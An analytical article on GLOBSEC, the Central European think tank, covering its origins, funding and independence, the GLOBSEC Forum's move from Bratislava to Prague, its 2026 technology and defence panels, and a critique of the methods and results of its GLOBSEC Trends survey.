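# GLOBSEC: the Central European think tank and its work on security, disinformation and artificial intelligence

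## Where GLOBSEC came from, how it is organised and who pays for it

GLOBSEC is a non-governmental think tank from Bratislava, the capital of Slovakia. It holds a large annual security conference, the GLOBSEC Forum, which has met in Prague since 2024. It also runs an international opinion survey, GLOBSEC Trends, and publishes research on defence, disinformation, the economy and technology. It presents itself as a voice for Central and Eastern Europe, meaning the formerly communist countries between Germany and Russia, most of which now belong to the European Union and NATO.

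Some terms in GLOBSEC's research need defining. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI, is the EU's term for deliberate, coordinated manipulation of public debate by foreign actors, whether or not the content is false. Technological sovereignty is a state's or the EU's ability to control the technologies it depends on.

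### From a diplomats' association to a think tank

The oldest part of GLOBSEC is the Slovak Atlantic Commission. A group of young Slovak diplomats founded it in 1993, the year Slovakia became independent, to press for entry into NATO and the EU. The fullest outside account of these years is Alexander Graef's chapter *Let's forget that Slovakia is small* (2024), which draws on interviews with several GLOBSEC employees in 2022. Rastislav Káčer, a founder of the Commission who later became ambassador to Washington and foreign minister, recalled that "we were in diapers as a country". Under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia drifted towards authoritarian rule, missed NATO's first round of enlargement and was left out of the EU's 1997 offer of membership talks. The Commission faded during the 1990s, largely because its members were diplomats with postings abroad. Káčer, for example, spent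 most of 1994 to 1998 at NATO headquarters in Brussels.

In 1999, the year after Mečiar lost power, students at Matej Bel University in Banská Bystrica, in central Slovakia, founded the Euro-Atlantic Centre, which organised seminars and conferences with initial support from several Western embassies. Most of its founders soon moved into government or international work. Two joined the foreign ministry, one advised the government on economics, and the first president, Mário Nicolini, became an adviser at the defence ministry. Róbert Vass succeeded him as president of the Centre.

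In mid-2005, shortly before finishing university, Vass and a few colleagues proposed an international conference on security from a Slovak point of view to Ivan Korčok, a state secretary at the foreign ministry. One GLOBSEC employee told Graef that the diplomats saw it as a "naïve, idealistic thing". They still offered a small budget and the ministry's conference hall, and about 100 guests came to the first meeting that October.

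Around the same time, Vass learned that the Atlantic Treaty Association, the international federation to which the Commission belonged, had nearly expelled it. The foreign ministry let him arrange elections, amend the statute and find a grant for the membership fee. He saw this as a short-term job until Martin Bútora, a leading activist of the 1989 revolution and a former ambassador to Washington, encouraged him to become the Commission's president. The students had the time and enthusiasm to run the Commission, and they gained the diplomats' contacts. Káčer took over the presidency in July 2008.

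The Commission later created a think tank, the Central European Policy Institute, and a sister organisation, the Centre for European Affairs. The network took the name Central European Strategy Council. At the 2016 conference, Vass announced that the whole network would take the conference's name, GLOBSEC, and the think tank became the GLOBSEC Policy Institute.

Sources differ on when the Tatra Summit, an annual economic conference in the Slovak mountains, began. Graef gives 2011. A GLOBSEC brochure from 2024 gives 2014, but the organisation's overview of 2023, published the same year as the brochure, counts that autumn's summit as the twelfth, which implies a start in 2012 if the summit was held every year (GLOBSEC 2024).

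### One name, several legal bodies

GLOBSEC is a group centred on a civic association, which is the usual Slovak legal form for a non-profit body with members. A 2023 contract with Slovakia's finance ministry gives the association's registered seat as Banská Bystrica, where the students had gone to university, but its working headquarters are in Bratislava. The association's accounts for 2025 give its founding date as 12 May 1993 and its founders as Káčer, Vass and Milan Solár. Vass was still a student in 2005, so 1993 is presumably when the Slovak Atlantic Commission was founded, and the present association looks like the Commission under a new name. The accounts list Solár as the sole member of the statutory body and leave the space for a supervisory body empty.

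A limited company also called Globsec has existed since February 2017 at the association's Bratislava address and had between 10 and 19 employees in 2025, according to EMIS's commercial company profile, *Globsec S.R.O. (Slovakia)*. The association also owned all of a joint-stock company for a congress and cultural centre. That company ceased to exist in October 2025.

The GLOBSEC US Foundation in Washington is a separate American non-profit. Its purpose is to strengthen the presence of Central Europe in US policy circles, according to GLOBSEC's profile on disinfocode.eu, where signatories of the EU's code on disinformation file their reports. Petr Pudil, an investor who also sits on GLOBSEC's main board, is its president. The foundation's own board includes Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general. GLOBSEC has given both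 2022 and 2023 as the year the foundation began. A charity directory's entry, *GLOBSEC US FOUNDATION*, dates its American tax ruling to October 2023 and records revenue of $400,000 for that year and assets of only $39,218.

As of 2026, Vass is president of GLOBSEC and Daniel Braun is its chief executive. The board of directors had eight members in 2024. Wilhelm Molterer, a former vice-chancellor of Austria, chaired it, and the former Hungarian prime minister Gordon Bajnai was his deputy. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and the political scientist Ivan Krastev were also members. An International Advisory Council of more than 40 former heads of government, ministers, generals and business people gives strategic advice and makes introductions. The council's American members, who had begun as an informal circle of friends of Slovak ambassadors, contributed a lot to the conference's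 early growth by bringing colleagues along.

The GLOBSEC Policy Institute carries out GLOBSEC's research. It began under that name with four programmes, on defence and security, energy, the future of Europe, and Europe's neighbourhood. By 2024 GLOBSEC listed five programme areas: security, democracy and resilience, economy and business, Europe's role in the world, and Ukraine. The Centre for Democracy and Resilience works on disinformation and public opinion, and the GLOBSEC GeoTech Center covers technology.

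The group has offices in Bratislava, Prague, Brussels, Vienna, Kyiv and Washington. Graef found that the Brussels office, which opened in January 2020, had only two permanent positions, in a city where several dozen American and Western European institutions compete for the same officials' attention. An employee said it opened because "we were too big for the region, yet too small for the world".

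GLOBSEC says it has more than 80 people from 13 nationalities. The association at its centre had an average of 10 employees in 2025, down from 11 the year before, and used 173 volunteers. Both figures can be right, since other entities also employ people and many may work on short contracts, but the 80 are unlikely to all be permanent researchers.

### How much money, and from whom

In May 2022 a GLOBSEC employee told Graef that the organisation's annual budget averaged about €6 million. Three Slovak ministries (foreign affairs, defence, and investment and regional development) together paid less than a third of the conference budget, and a similar share of the budgets for the other events and for the organisation as a whole. Graef compared GLOBSEC's finances with those of the Munich Security Conference, the German meeting on which GLOBSEC and most of its regional rivals modelled themselves.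 Munich's revenue was similar in size: €2.7 million in 2014, €9.5 million in 2019 and €6.7 million in the pandemic year 2020/21. But Munich got more than two thirds of its budget from the private sector, whereas GLOBSEC relied mainly on international organisations and the Slovak state.

The mix of funders looked different in 2023, when companies were the largest group. GLOBSEC put its total income that year, across all its entities, at almost €8 million from 87 partners.

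| Share of funding, 2023 | Companies | Governments and public institutions | Foundations and NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBSEC as a whole | 42% | 38% | about 20% |
| GLOBSEC Forum | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| Tatra Summit | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The way GLOBSEC labels its funders may explain part of the difference from Graef's account. Its "foundations and NGOs" include the International Visegrad Fund, which four Central European governments finance, the National Endowment for Democracy, which gets most of its money from the US Congress, and the Marshall Center, a German-American defence institution. Counting the whole category as public money would raise the public share from 38% to 58%, and the true figure lies somewhere in between. Either way, GLOBSEC has moved closer to the Munich model but has not reached it.

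GLOBSEC's public funders in 2023 included the European Commission, the European Investment Bank, NATO's public diplomacy division, five Slovak ministries and the Slovak central bank. The governments of Britain, Canada, Taiwan and the United States also funded it. Its foundation funders included the Open Society Foundation and two German party foundations, the Konrad Adenauer and the Hanns Seidel.

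Ten companies gave more than €100,000 each, including Amazon, Google, the data-analysis firm Palantir, the arms makers KNDS and Saab, and the infrastructure investor Meridiam. Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and the German defence start-up Helsing each gave €50,000 or less, the lowest band. Technology firms supplied 23% of the corporate money, finance 20%, defence 19% and energy 13%. Defence companies therefore accounted for about 8% of all income, or a little over €600,000, and technology companies for nearly 10%.

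GLOBSEC published these bands and percentages but withheld the exact sums, citing confidentiality agreements. Outsiders can see who paid and roughly how much, but cannot identify the largest donor.

The Slovak public registers fill some of this gap. The accounts that GLOBSEC filed for 2025 list some donors and the amounts they gave. They cover only the Slovak association, which spent about €4.0 million, so they do not show whether the group as a whole has grown or shrunk since 2023. Contributions from other organisations came to €2.49 million. The largest was €350,000 from the Anwar Gargash Diplomatic Academy, the training school for diplomats in the United Arab Emirates. The foundation of the investment group BPD Partners gave €200,000, an entity listed as "Postal Saving Bank" gave €165,000, and Taiwan's representative office in Bratislava gave €163,188. Grants brought in another €805,000,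 much of it from the European Commission and its agencies. No Slovak ministry is among the named donors, though about €1.9 million of the contributions and grants is listed as "other".

### Is it independent and non-partisan?

GLOBSEC's *Report September 2025* (2025), a filing under the EU's disinformation code, describes the organisation as "independent, non-partisan" and non-governmental. It bases this claim on published rules, under which no partner should supply more than 15% of annual revenue. In 2023 the largest supplied about 10%. GLOBSEC's own governing bodies make its decisions. Staff check whether a donor's values fit the mission, and the governing bodies must approve doubtful donors before any cooperation begins. GLOBSEC publishes the names of its partners, files yearly financial statements in the EU Transparency Register, and submits publicly funded projects to audits, which it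 says have produced no significant findings.

These are real constraints, and the lists of names are more than many think tanks offer. But the cap is loose enough that one donor could provide €1.2 million of an €8 million income. The Munich Security Conference's limit is 8%, according to its *Annual Reports* page. The Emirati academy's €350,000 was roughly 9% of the Slovak association's income in 2025, well under GLOBSEC's cap. But the academy belongs to an unelected government, which makes it an odd lead donor for an organisation that says it is "deeply committed" to democratic governance.

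A cap also doesn't address donors who have a role in the organisation. Pudil, the board member, co-founded BPD Partners, whose foundation made the €200,000 gift. Meridiam's chief executive is on the advisory council. Executives of KNDS and of the European land-systems arm of General Dynamics sit on GLOBSEC's Future Security and Defence Council, which argues for stronger European defence, and both companies were among the larger donors of 2023. These ties are not secret, and arms makers have knowledge of defence that a think tank needs. Nor are the ties evidence that anyone bought a conclusion. But GLOBSEC's published guidelines on independence contain no rule for donors with such roles, and GLOBSEC tells prospective supporters in its brochure that they will "help drive policy change in-line with business priorities". Readers of a GLOBSEC paper on defence procurement or technology regulation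 have good reason to check the donor list first.

In its brochure, GLOBSEC presents "transparent and project-based funding" as what keeps it independent, since no single patron funds the whole organisation. Graef considers the dependence on project money a weakness, because public sponsorship cannot pay for permanent posts, so the organisation relies on short-term contracts and student volunteers and must keep raising funds. Both effects are plausible, but the second seems more serious for research. Many small donors cannot dictate a finding, but together they can determine which subjects get studied, because GLOBSEC has little unrestricted money for topics that no donor wants to fund. At the end of 2025 the Slovak association held only about €211,000 in cash, less than three weeks of its spending, although partners and grant-givers owed it far more.

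GLOBSEC's ties to the Slovak state were for a long time the most obvious reason to question its claim to be independent. Foreign ministers signed the conference invitations jointly with GLOBSEC and used the event for their own meetings, and Graef concluded that it had become an extension of Slovak foreign policymaking. His judgement fits the years he studied but fits less well after 2024, when the Forum moved to Czechia amid criticism from Slovakia's political leadership, according to media reports cited in European Sources Online's *GLOBSEC Forum 2024* (2024).

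GLOBSEC has links through people and money to the European People's Party, the alliance of Europe's centre-right parties. Mikuláš Dzurinda, a former Slovak prime minister and president of the alliance's think tank, the Martens Centre, was on GLOBSEC's advisory council in 2024. The two German foundations that gave money in 2023 are close to the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, both members of the alliance. An entry on the Martens Centre's website describes GLOBSEC as independent and non-partisan and mentions no formal tie to the Centre, but it is weak evidence because it is old, with a former address and the four original research programmes. GLOBSEC also has links to the left. Bajnai led a government that depended on Hungary's Socialists, and the council has included Maroš Šefčovič and Miroslav Lajčák, who both owed high office to Slovakia's left-wing Smer party.

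The people GLOBSEC associates with lean towards the centre-right, but it doesn't belong to a party. It has openly supported NATO, the EU and the alliance with the United States from the beginning. In the 1990s, arguing for that position put the Commission's founders in opposition to Mečiar's government, and Slovak parties still disagree about how closely to align with Brussels, Washington and Moscow.

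## The annual forum and its move from Bratislava to Prague

Much of GLOBSEC's claim to influence rests on the GLOBSEC Forum, a three-day annual event. Politicians, generals, executives and researchers debate on stage, and ministers meet privately during the breaks.

### How the forum works

After the first conference went well, the Slovak foreign minister began to co-sign the invitations. A minister's office can easily ignore a letter from the staff of a small organisation, but one co-signed by a fellow minister is "a very different story", as an employee told Graef. The minister also promoted the conference in person on trips to Brussels and elsewhere.

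The Slovak ambassadors' American friends, including Damon Wilson, Kurt Volker and Ian Brzezinski, did similar work in Washington. All three had served under George W. Bush. Wilson would tell colleagues that he went to the forum every year and that they should come with him.

NATO also helped the forum attract ministers. The alliance's defence ministers met informally in Bratislava in October 2009, a month before that year's forum, and the Slovak Atlantic Commission ran a side conference. An employee said it was "much easier" to get ministers back once they knew the city. Between 2009 and 2011 the number of speakers tripled, and the forum moved from the foreign ministry to the parliament and then to a five-star hotel on the Danube.

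Attendance kept growing. The figures below come from Graef for 2005 and 2019, the Slovak Foreign Ministry's *Ideas from Bratislava's strategic conference are shaping the security architecture* for 2023, Vision of Humanity's *Europe pushes for strategic autonomy as GLOBSEC Forum 2025 sounds defence alarm* (2025), and, for 2026, *GLOBSEC Forum 2026* by GLOBSEC's communications director, Nerad (2026).

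| Year | City | Guests | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bratislava | about 100 | mostly Slovakia and its region |
| 2019 | Bratislava | more than 750 | 64 |
| 2023 | Bratislava | about 1,300 | 63 |
| 2025 | Prague | more than 2,000 | 78 |
| 2026 | Prague | more than 2,400 | 86 |

These numbers probably all come from the organiser. Even the forecasts for 2024, the first year in Prague, differed. Vass expected more than 2,000 guests from 70 countries, according to *Globsec* (2024) by the Slovak news agency TASR. The Estonian parliament, the Riigikogu, put the figure at around 1,500 in *Hussar is taking part in the GLOBSEC Forum in Prague* (2024). The forum has grown either way, but the seniority of its guests matters more than their number, and almost 20 foreign ministers came in 2026.

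Most of the main debates are public, and GLOBSEC streams them online. Other sessions are closed to varying degrees. In 2026, according to the programme published by GLOBSEC (2026), a discussion of NATO's future followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A session on Taiwan and Europe was off the record. A defence roundtable, which required a separate invitation and lasted more than three hours, brought company executives together with officials from NATO and the European Defence Agency.

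Outside organisations also host side sessions. The Hanns Seidel Foundation hosted one on the EU's single market, and its chairman, Markus Ferber, had a solo interview on a public stage. The foundation and Taiwan's government were both among GLOBSEC's funders in 2023. This doesn't prove that either paid for its slot, but GLOBSEC's programme doesn't show which sessions its staff chose on merit and which came with a partnership.

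Ministers also use the forum for private meetings. Slovakia's foreign minister would decide in advance which colleagues to see and what to raise, and could meet them all in one building within two or three days. Káčer called this "corridor diplomacy".

Government records confirm that officials meet one another at the forum. In 2024 a Slovenian state secretary sat on one panel and held two bilateral meetings, according to the government's *State Secretary Marko Štucin attends GLOBSEC Forum in Prague* (2024). In 2026 the Czech president met Moldova's president and a vice-president of the European Commission, among others, according to his office's *President Pavel Attended the GLOBSEC International Security Conference* (2026). These records rarely include the outcome of a meeting. When the Czech prime minister Andrej Babiš met his Slovak counterpart at the 2019 forum, they discussed their positions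 before an EU summit, and Babiš then declined to talk about names, according to the Czech government's *Prime Minister Babiš attended the GLOBSEC Forum in Bratislava* (2019).

### Did it raise Slovakia's standing?

Graef argues that hosting the forum gave Slovakia a way to raise its standing in NATO and the EU, both of which it had joined in 2004. The country had little money or military power to do this with, and hosting was a cheaper option. Important guests bring prestige to the place where they meet, and the hosts get to know them and can put their own subjects on the agenda.

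West Germany had done something similar with a conference in Munich from 1963. The conference's founder wanted German politicians to understand American thinking before it became NATO policy. GLOBSEC, however, spoke for Central and Eastern Europe as a whole, because its staff doubted that Slovakia alone could attract enough attention.

Graef lists 14 other policy conferences that started in the region between 2004 and 2021. If every capital has a forum, having one no longer sets a country apart, so the argument needs evidence that the GLOBSEC forum achieved something.

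His best example is the meeting of the Greek and Turkish foreign ministers at the forum in October 2020. Their countries' warships had confronted each other in the Eastern Mediterranean that summer. In Bratislava the ministers agreed to set a date for new negotiations, and one observer described the mood as "cordial, almost jovial". A GLOBSEC employee added that they secretly agreed to a monthly phone call, which "did reduce tensions". But within days Turkey sent a survey ship back into the disputed waters, and the talks resumed only in January 2021. The forum was useful as a convenient place for the ministers to meet, but its effect on the dispute was small or at least slow.

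The June 2019 meeting between presidents Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia and Hashim Thaçi of Kosovo is weaker evidence. Their official dialogue had been frozen for more than six months over a possible land swap, Kosovo's tax on Serbian goods and Serbia's efforts to keep Kosovo out of international organisations. Graef concedes that the meeting settled none of this directly, but says it contributed to a later renewal of dialogue, after Lajčák, until then Slovakia's foreign minister, became the EU's envoy for the talks. The new envoy seems a more likely cause than the meeting a year earlier.

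His other two cases are about recognition, and the evidence for them is firmer. Sonja Licht, who leads one of the organisations behind the Belgrade Security Forum, said publicly that GLOBSEC had inspired it. In 2019 GLOBSEC was the only organisation from its region among the hosts of NATO Engages, the public event beside the alliance's London summit. NATO then commissioned six online conferences from it for NATO 2030, a review of the alliance's future. The conferences covered how NATO should work with companies on critical infrastructure, defence innovation and new technologies. So NATO regarded GLOBSEC as a competent partner, but this doesn't show whether the conferences changed the review.

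Graef's cases end in 2021, so they leave out the best-known speech at the forum. In May 2023 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in Bratislava that France had sometimes missed opportunities to listen to Central and Eastern Europe. This reversed a remark by Jacques Chirac, who in 2003 had told the region that it had missed an opportunity to keep quiet. Macron also called for tangible security guarantees for Ukraine. Commentators have since often described the speech as a turning point in French policy towards the region. In *GLOBSEC 2023 Bratislava Forum*, GLOBSEC's spokeswoman, Kunová, listed the need for such guarantees among the conference's outcomes. That seems to give the conference too much credit, since Macron had presumably made up his mind before he arrived and chose the forum because his message was meant for the region.

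Much of Graef's account of how the forum works behind the scenes depends on anonymous GLOBSEC employees. The story about Wilson, the description of the ministry's sideline meetings and the claim about the monthly phone call all come from interviews dated 28 May 2022. The interviewees were in a position to know, but they had an interest in the forum looking effective.

Graef says this success was limited. He cites a 2016 study in which Slovakia still ranked low within NATO, level with Hungary and Czechia and behind Norway, Denmark and Belgium. The study is too old to show the forum's later effect on Slovakia. His other point is stronger. Western officials value GLOBSEC as a place to reach Central and Eastern Europe, so each visit also confirms that they have to make a special effort to reach the region. When asked about Munich, an employee said that a comparison "is not possible".

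The American network has also weakened since those interviews. Bryce Wakefield, who attended in 2026 as GLOBSEC's guest, noticed few prominent Americans beyond a former defense secretary and two or three officials from earlier administrations (*Is Europe Getting Its Mojo Back?*, Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026). The Americans who spoke insisted almost in unison that the United States is not Donald Trump (Petrovič, *Globsec Forum 2026 v Prahe*, 2026). Former officials can still bring their friends, but they offer much less access to the people now in power in Washington.

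### Why the forum left Bratislava

In 2012 Robert Fico, then Slovakia's prime minister, called GLOBSEC a "great diplomatic success". He returned to office after the 2023 election, leading a coalition that opposed military aid to Ukraine. He declared that the rule of "political NGOs" was over. That December Andrej Danko, leader of the far-right Slovak National Party, asked his coalition partners to end all state funding for GLOBSEC. Fico said he would rather give the money to Matica slovenská, a national heritage organisation. GLOBSEC replied that it would work with any government that supported Slovakia's membership of the EU and NATO.

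It is unclear whether the government cut its funding for the conference. *Central Europe's top security conference moves to Prague* (Sybera, 2024) reports that it did so in December. *Globsec, Slovakia's biggest high-level annual event, may quit Bratislava* (The Slovak Spectator, 2024), published two months later, mentions Danko's demand but no cut. GLOBSEC said at the time that the state covered no more than a tenth of the conference budget. Losing that much would hurt but would be unlikely to force a conference abroad. Losing the foreign minister as a co-host would probably have been worse, given how the invitations worked.

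GLOBSEC's explanation for the move has shifted. In February 2024 its spokeswoman blamed the lack of a congress centre, said that 1,500 guests had become hard to accommodate and named Prague and Warsaw as better equipped. GLOBSEC (2024) announced the move on 5 March as a way to strengthen its Central European brand and spread its activities across the region, and did not mention the Slovak government. Vass came closer to a political reason that August, when he told Czech television that GLOBSEC had looked for large enough premises and a "stable political situation". In e15's *Česká soft power sílí. Globsec chce propojit bezpečnost s byznysem*, in November 2026, he stressed the need for a city where GLOBSEC could work well with national institutions and business.

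The complaint about space is credible. GLOBSEC had considered moving for several years, its association owned a company for a congress centre, and the forum has grown by more than 1,000 guests since it left. The stated aim of spreading activities across the region now looks less credible. GLOBSEC (2024) presented Prague as the first stop of a "rotating" forum, and Bratislava was supposed to stay in the rotation. All three forums since then have taken place in Prague, and Nerad now describes the city's role as permanent.

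Most outside commentators point to politics. Sybera wrote that the forum moved after losing the government's support, and Radio Prague International's *President Pavel to launch Globsec conference on Friday* says it moved "following repeated criticism" from Fico. Even Hungarian Conservative's *Slovakia Confronts Its NGOs*, which is unsympathetic to GLOBSEC, mentions tension with the government. But "after" and "following" establish only the order of events, not the cause. Wakefield writes both that the forum had outgrown its home and that it was hard to imagine such a pro-Ukrainian gathering operating comfortably under Fico. This combination fits the evidence best. Lack of space explains why GLOBSEC wanted to move, and the change of government may explain why it moved in 2024, though nobody who made the decision has said so outright.

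The Czech state then took over the role that the Slovak state had played. President Petr Pavel became the forum's patron, and in May 2024 the foreign ministry signed an agreement to help prepare it, according to the Czech Foreign Ministry's *MFA and GLOBSEC signed a Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation* (2024). The ministry's *Minister Lipavský at the GLOBSEC Forum in Prague* (2024) records that the Czech foreign minister planned to meet his Moldovan, Romanian and Lithuanian counterparts during the first Prague forum. This supports Graef's view that governments see diplomatic value in hosting. A year before the move, the Slovak foreign ministry had boasted that decisions on global challenges "are being made in Bratislava", so the move also shows that a host country can lose that value quickly.

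### The technology agenda in 2026

The Prague GeoTech Summit, on technology and security, has run alongside the forum since 2024. John Allen, the retired American general on the board of GLOBSEC's US foundation, leads it. Before the first summit, Vass said he wanted technology executives and politicians to start shaping rules for technology companies, and that this was why Microsoft's president was coming.

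Vass opened the 2026 forum by saying that Europe must treat artificial intelligence as a question of sovereignty. GLOBSEC's summary of the speech gives no details of what this would require, but the panels that followed were more specific. The first panel ended with a forecast that in ten years Europe would most regret not having secured control over its own data. In the next session, Lisa Monaco of Microsoft presented the company's figures on how widely countries use AI. The leading countries, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, owed their position more to public-sector use, training and models in local languages than to frontier research.

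Monaco may well be right about what drives adoption, but a country can adopt AI quickly and still depend entirely on foreign suppliers, of which Microsoft is one of the largest. Fast adoption could therefore leave Europe with less of the control that Vass was asking for. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke for the other approach and outlined plans to build European capacity in AI, chips, quantum technology and cybersecurity.

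President Pavel, in conversation with Allen, said that American speed and European regulation complement each other, and that a quarrel between democracies over models of governance would mainly help China. But he also praised Ukraine for redesigning drones within days of testing them at the front, and said that Europe's procurement and legislative systems cannot match that pace and must change. An hour later, Micael Johansson, the head of the Swedish arms maker Saab, said more bluntly that the EU should revisit the burden that its AI Act, the main European law on the technology, places on industrial uses. If Johansson is right, regulation and speed sometimes conflict, and Pavel did not say which should give way when they do.

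The panel on drone swarms, which GLOBSEC organised with the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, concluded that slow procurement, differing national approval rules and dependence on American capital hold Europe back, rather than technology. Brigadier General Rietbergen proposed a network of hubs where companies could test drones, fail, improve them and win contracts before they had a perfect product, and all the panellists agreed. Tarja Jaakkola, NATO's assistant secretary general for the defence industry, wanted governments to pay for the capacity to produce and innovate, not only for finished systems.

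Serhii Kupriienko, who heads the Ukrainian company Swarmer, went furthest, arguing that battle is already too fast and complicated for people to manage. He said machines will inevitably direct other machines, and democracies can only choose whether to build such systems transparently. Swarmer sells software for drone swarms, so he has first-hand knowledge of these systems and a commercial reason to call them inevitable. GLOBSEC had asked in the programme who would control the command systems, but its summary does not explain who would be responsible when a swarm kills the wrong people.

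The panel on digital defence reached a similar conclusion. General Fetter described Germany's plan to build a shared digital backbone and weapons that can be updated through software, while making better use of data and AI. Brian Moran described how old and new systems were linked within hours at a NATO exercise. The panel took this as proof that interoperability, the ability of allied forces and their systems to work together, is already technically possible, and that the obstacles are culture, slow purchasing and a lack of political will to enforce open standards. One exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The speakers named in GLOBSEC's summaries of the technology panels are officials, officers and people from industry, with nobody from a civil-liberties group, a trade union or an organisation that works on the laws of war.

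The GeoTech Center also hosted a side session on getting AI into factories, hospitals, logistics, energy and public services. The session was based on the premise that regulation alone doesn't produce adoption, and its topic was how Europe could move from a "compliance-first to an adoption-first mindset". To show the urgency, the invitation stated that 51% of Europe's highest-growth start-ups are considering relocating outside Europe and that €191 billion in potential economic value is at stake. GLOBSEC gave no source for either figure and didn't explain which start-ups count as highest-growth, how many of them answered, or over what period the €191 billion would arrive. Even if the 51% is accurate, far fewer firms may move than are considering it. GLOBSEC also listed no speakers for the session.

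## Opinion surveys and disinformation research

The forum tries to influence the officials who attend, while GLOBSEC Trends reaches the general public, mostly through the press. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Resilience help write it. One of them, Katarína Klingová, explained the latest results to the investigative outlet VSquare (Kaňuchová (2026), in *What an Election Can Change*). GLOBSEC published the edition with those results on 13 November 2026, six months after the survey interviews.

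### How GLOBSEC Trends is made

The American polling company HarrisX (2026) surveyed 13,730 people online in 14 countries between 11 and 19 May 2026. It recruited them from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. Each country's sample had 1,010 people, except Estonia's, which had 600. HarrisX weighted the answers where necessary so that each sample resembled the country's adult population.

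For a random sample of n people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about 0.98/√n. The 0.5s represent an evenly split opinion, which produces the largest margin. The margin is 0.98/31.8, or 3.1 percentage points, for 1,010 people and 0.98/24.5, or 4.0 points, for 600. HarrisX published the same margins.

The margin of error for a difference between two countries is wider, up to about 4.4 points when each has 1,010 respondents, so some of the rankings in the press mean very little. The Sofia Globe's *GLOBSEC report* (2026) ranks Bulgaria 13th of 14 and Slovakia last for how prepared people think their country is for a major crisis, but the two are only one point apart, at 20% and 19%.

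The formula also assumes that participants were selected at random, but panel members chose to join, and they all use the internet. Weighting can make up for a shortage of older people, for example, but only if the older people on the panel think like those who never joined. The published margin is therefore best read as a minimum. Language may add a small error. HarrisX offered Russian in Ukraine, Estonia and Latvia, but only Slovak in Slovakia, where about 8% of the population belongs to the Hungarian minority.

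GLOBSEC's headline figures are averages over many countries, and they almost certainly count each country equally, regardless of population. HarrisX describes weighting only within each country, but the method can be inferred from the published results. According to GLOBSEC (2026), around half of people in Germany, France and the UK see the United States as a security threat, compared with 31% in Central and Eastern Europe and 35% in Europe as a whole. If all 13 European countries count equally, the average is (3 × 50 + 10 × 31)/13, which is 35%. If they are weighted by population, with roughly 220 million people in the three western countries and 130 million in the other ten, it is about 43%. A figure for "Europe" in GLOBSEC Trends therefore describes the average surveyed country and can differ considerably from a population-weighted average.

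### Views of artificial intelligence

In the 2026 survey, 71% of respondents were familiar with AI and 61% viewed it favourably, but only 16% were excited about it. 77% believed that AI will replace more jobs than it creates, which GLOBSEC calls bleaker than employers' projections, and 61% expected AI to make the world less stable.

These answers are compatible, since someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still expect colleagues to lose their jobs because of it. The low figure for excitement is harder to interpret, because someone who is calmly positive about a technology might not describe themselves as excited.

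Two features of the method probably make the results too positive. People who answer web surveys are likely to know more about AI than people who rarely go online, which would raise the 71%. Unease was highest in the West, while Central and Eastern Europe, above all Ukraine, was more optimistic. Ten of the 14 countries are in Central and Eastern Europe, and each counts as much as the United States or Germany, so an average weighted by population would be less optimistic.

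### Russian claims about the war

GLOBSEC mainly measures disinformation by asking survey respondents whether they agree with claims the Kremlin uses to justify the invasion of Ukraine. On average, 37% agreed that the alleged oppression of Russian speakers in Ukraine justified the invasion, and 35% agreed that Europe and the United States provoked it.

Bulgaria stands out on both claims, and GLOBSEC names Slovakia and Hungary as the other countries where such claims have spread most. The Bulgarian figures below and all the figures on energy come from the Sofia Globe. The other Slovak figures come from ta3's *Slováci chcú európsku armádu, no sami bojovať nechcú* (2026).

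| Share of respondents who | Bulgaria | Slovakia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree that oppression of Russian speakers justified the invasion | 65% | over half | 37% |
| agree that Europe and the US provoked the war | 58% | 44% | 35% |
| see Russia as a threat | 35% | 50% | 68% |
| would let their country buy Russian energy if costs ran high | 75% | 63% | 49% |

Bulgaria and Slovakia raise the averages only slightly. About a third of people in the other countries still agree with each claim.

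Hungary is Slovakia's most similar neighbour. In Hungary, 66% would allow purchases of Russian energy if costs were high, and Hungarians and Slovaks are the most willing to support concessions to Russia. Only 23% of Slovaks count the United States among their country's most important strategic partners, the lowest share in the survey, while 38% name Russia.

Vojíř (2026) reports in *Češi v nebezpečném světě* that more than half of Czechs would defend their country if it were attacked, compared with 47% of Slovaks. Yet Czechs are the least keen of all on an EU army, which two thirds of Slovaks want. According to Augustová (2026), in *Průzkum*, 76% of Czechs think EU policies may harm some industries, the highest share in any EU country surveyed. While 54% see membership as a threat to traditional values and sovereignty, 63% would vote to stay in the EU.

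### Can the results be compared with earlier years?

The 2025 edition was the tenth, according to *Resilient Minds, Ready Nations*, and had about 1,000 respondents in each country. Kaňuchová (2025), in *Central Europe at a Crossroads*, lists the nine countries it covered, all of them EU members in Central and Eastern Europe. The 2026 edition added Ukraine, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The overall averages for the two years therefore can't be compared, and only results for single countries can be, with care.

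In spring 2023, 85% of Poles, 71% of Czechs and 40% of Slovaks blamed Russia for the war in Ukraine, according to GLOBSEC figures cited by Mahdalová (2026) in *Na Slovensku viní z války Rusko 40 procent lidí, v Polsku 85*. In May 2026, almost two thirds of Slovaks held Russia mainly responsible. That would be a rise of around 25 points in three years, in a country whose prime minister, Robert Fico, says part of the West wants to provoke a war between NATO and Russia.

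Some of the rise may be real, but much of it could come from the change in method. The 2023 round used telephone interviews, which reach different people than a web panel does. Respondents also tend to answer more frankly on a form than to an interviewer. The question seems to have changed too, as respondents in 2023 apparently had to pick one main culprit. In 2026 they must have judged several statements separately, because the Slovak shares for Russia's responsibility, the oppression claim and the provocation claim add up to more than 150%.

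How the survey treats undecided people could also affect comparisons with earlier rounds. Some of the 2026 results don't include them. Among Americans, 54% want their country to uphold the post-war order and 46% would rather it focused on its own interests, a total of 100%. If earlier rounds counted "don't know" as an answer and this one didn't, the share for every other answer would rise without anyone changing their mind.

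It is safer to treat GLOBSEC's 2026 results as a new baseline than to compare them with earlier years. The ranking of countries seems more reliable than the exact percentages. Mahdalová reports that in the spring 2026 Eurobarometer, the EU's own opinion survey, 46% of Bulgarians, 27% of Slovaks and 15% of Czechs had a positive view of Russia. Bulgaria is also well ahead of Slovakia on GLOBSEC's questions about Russia.

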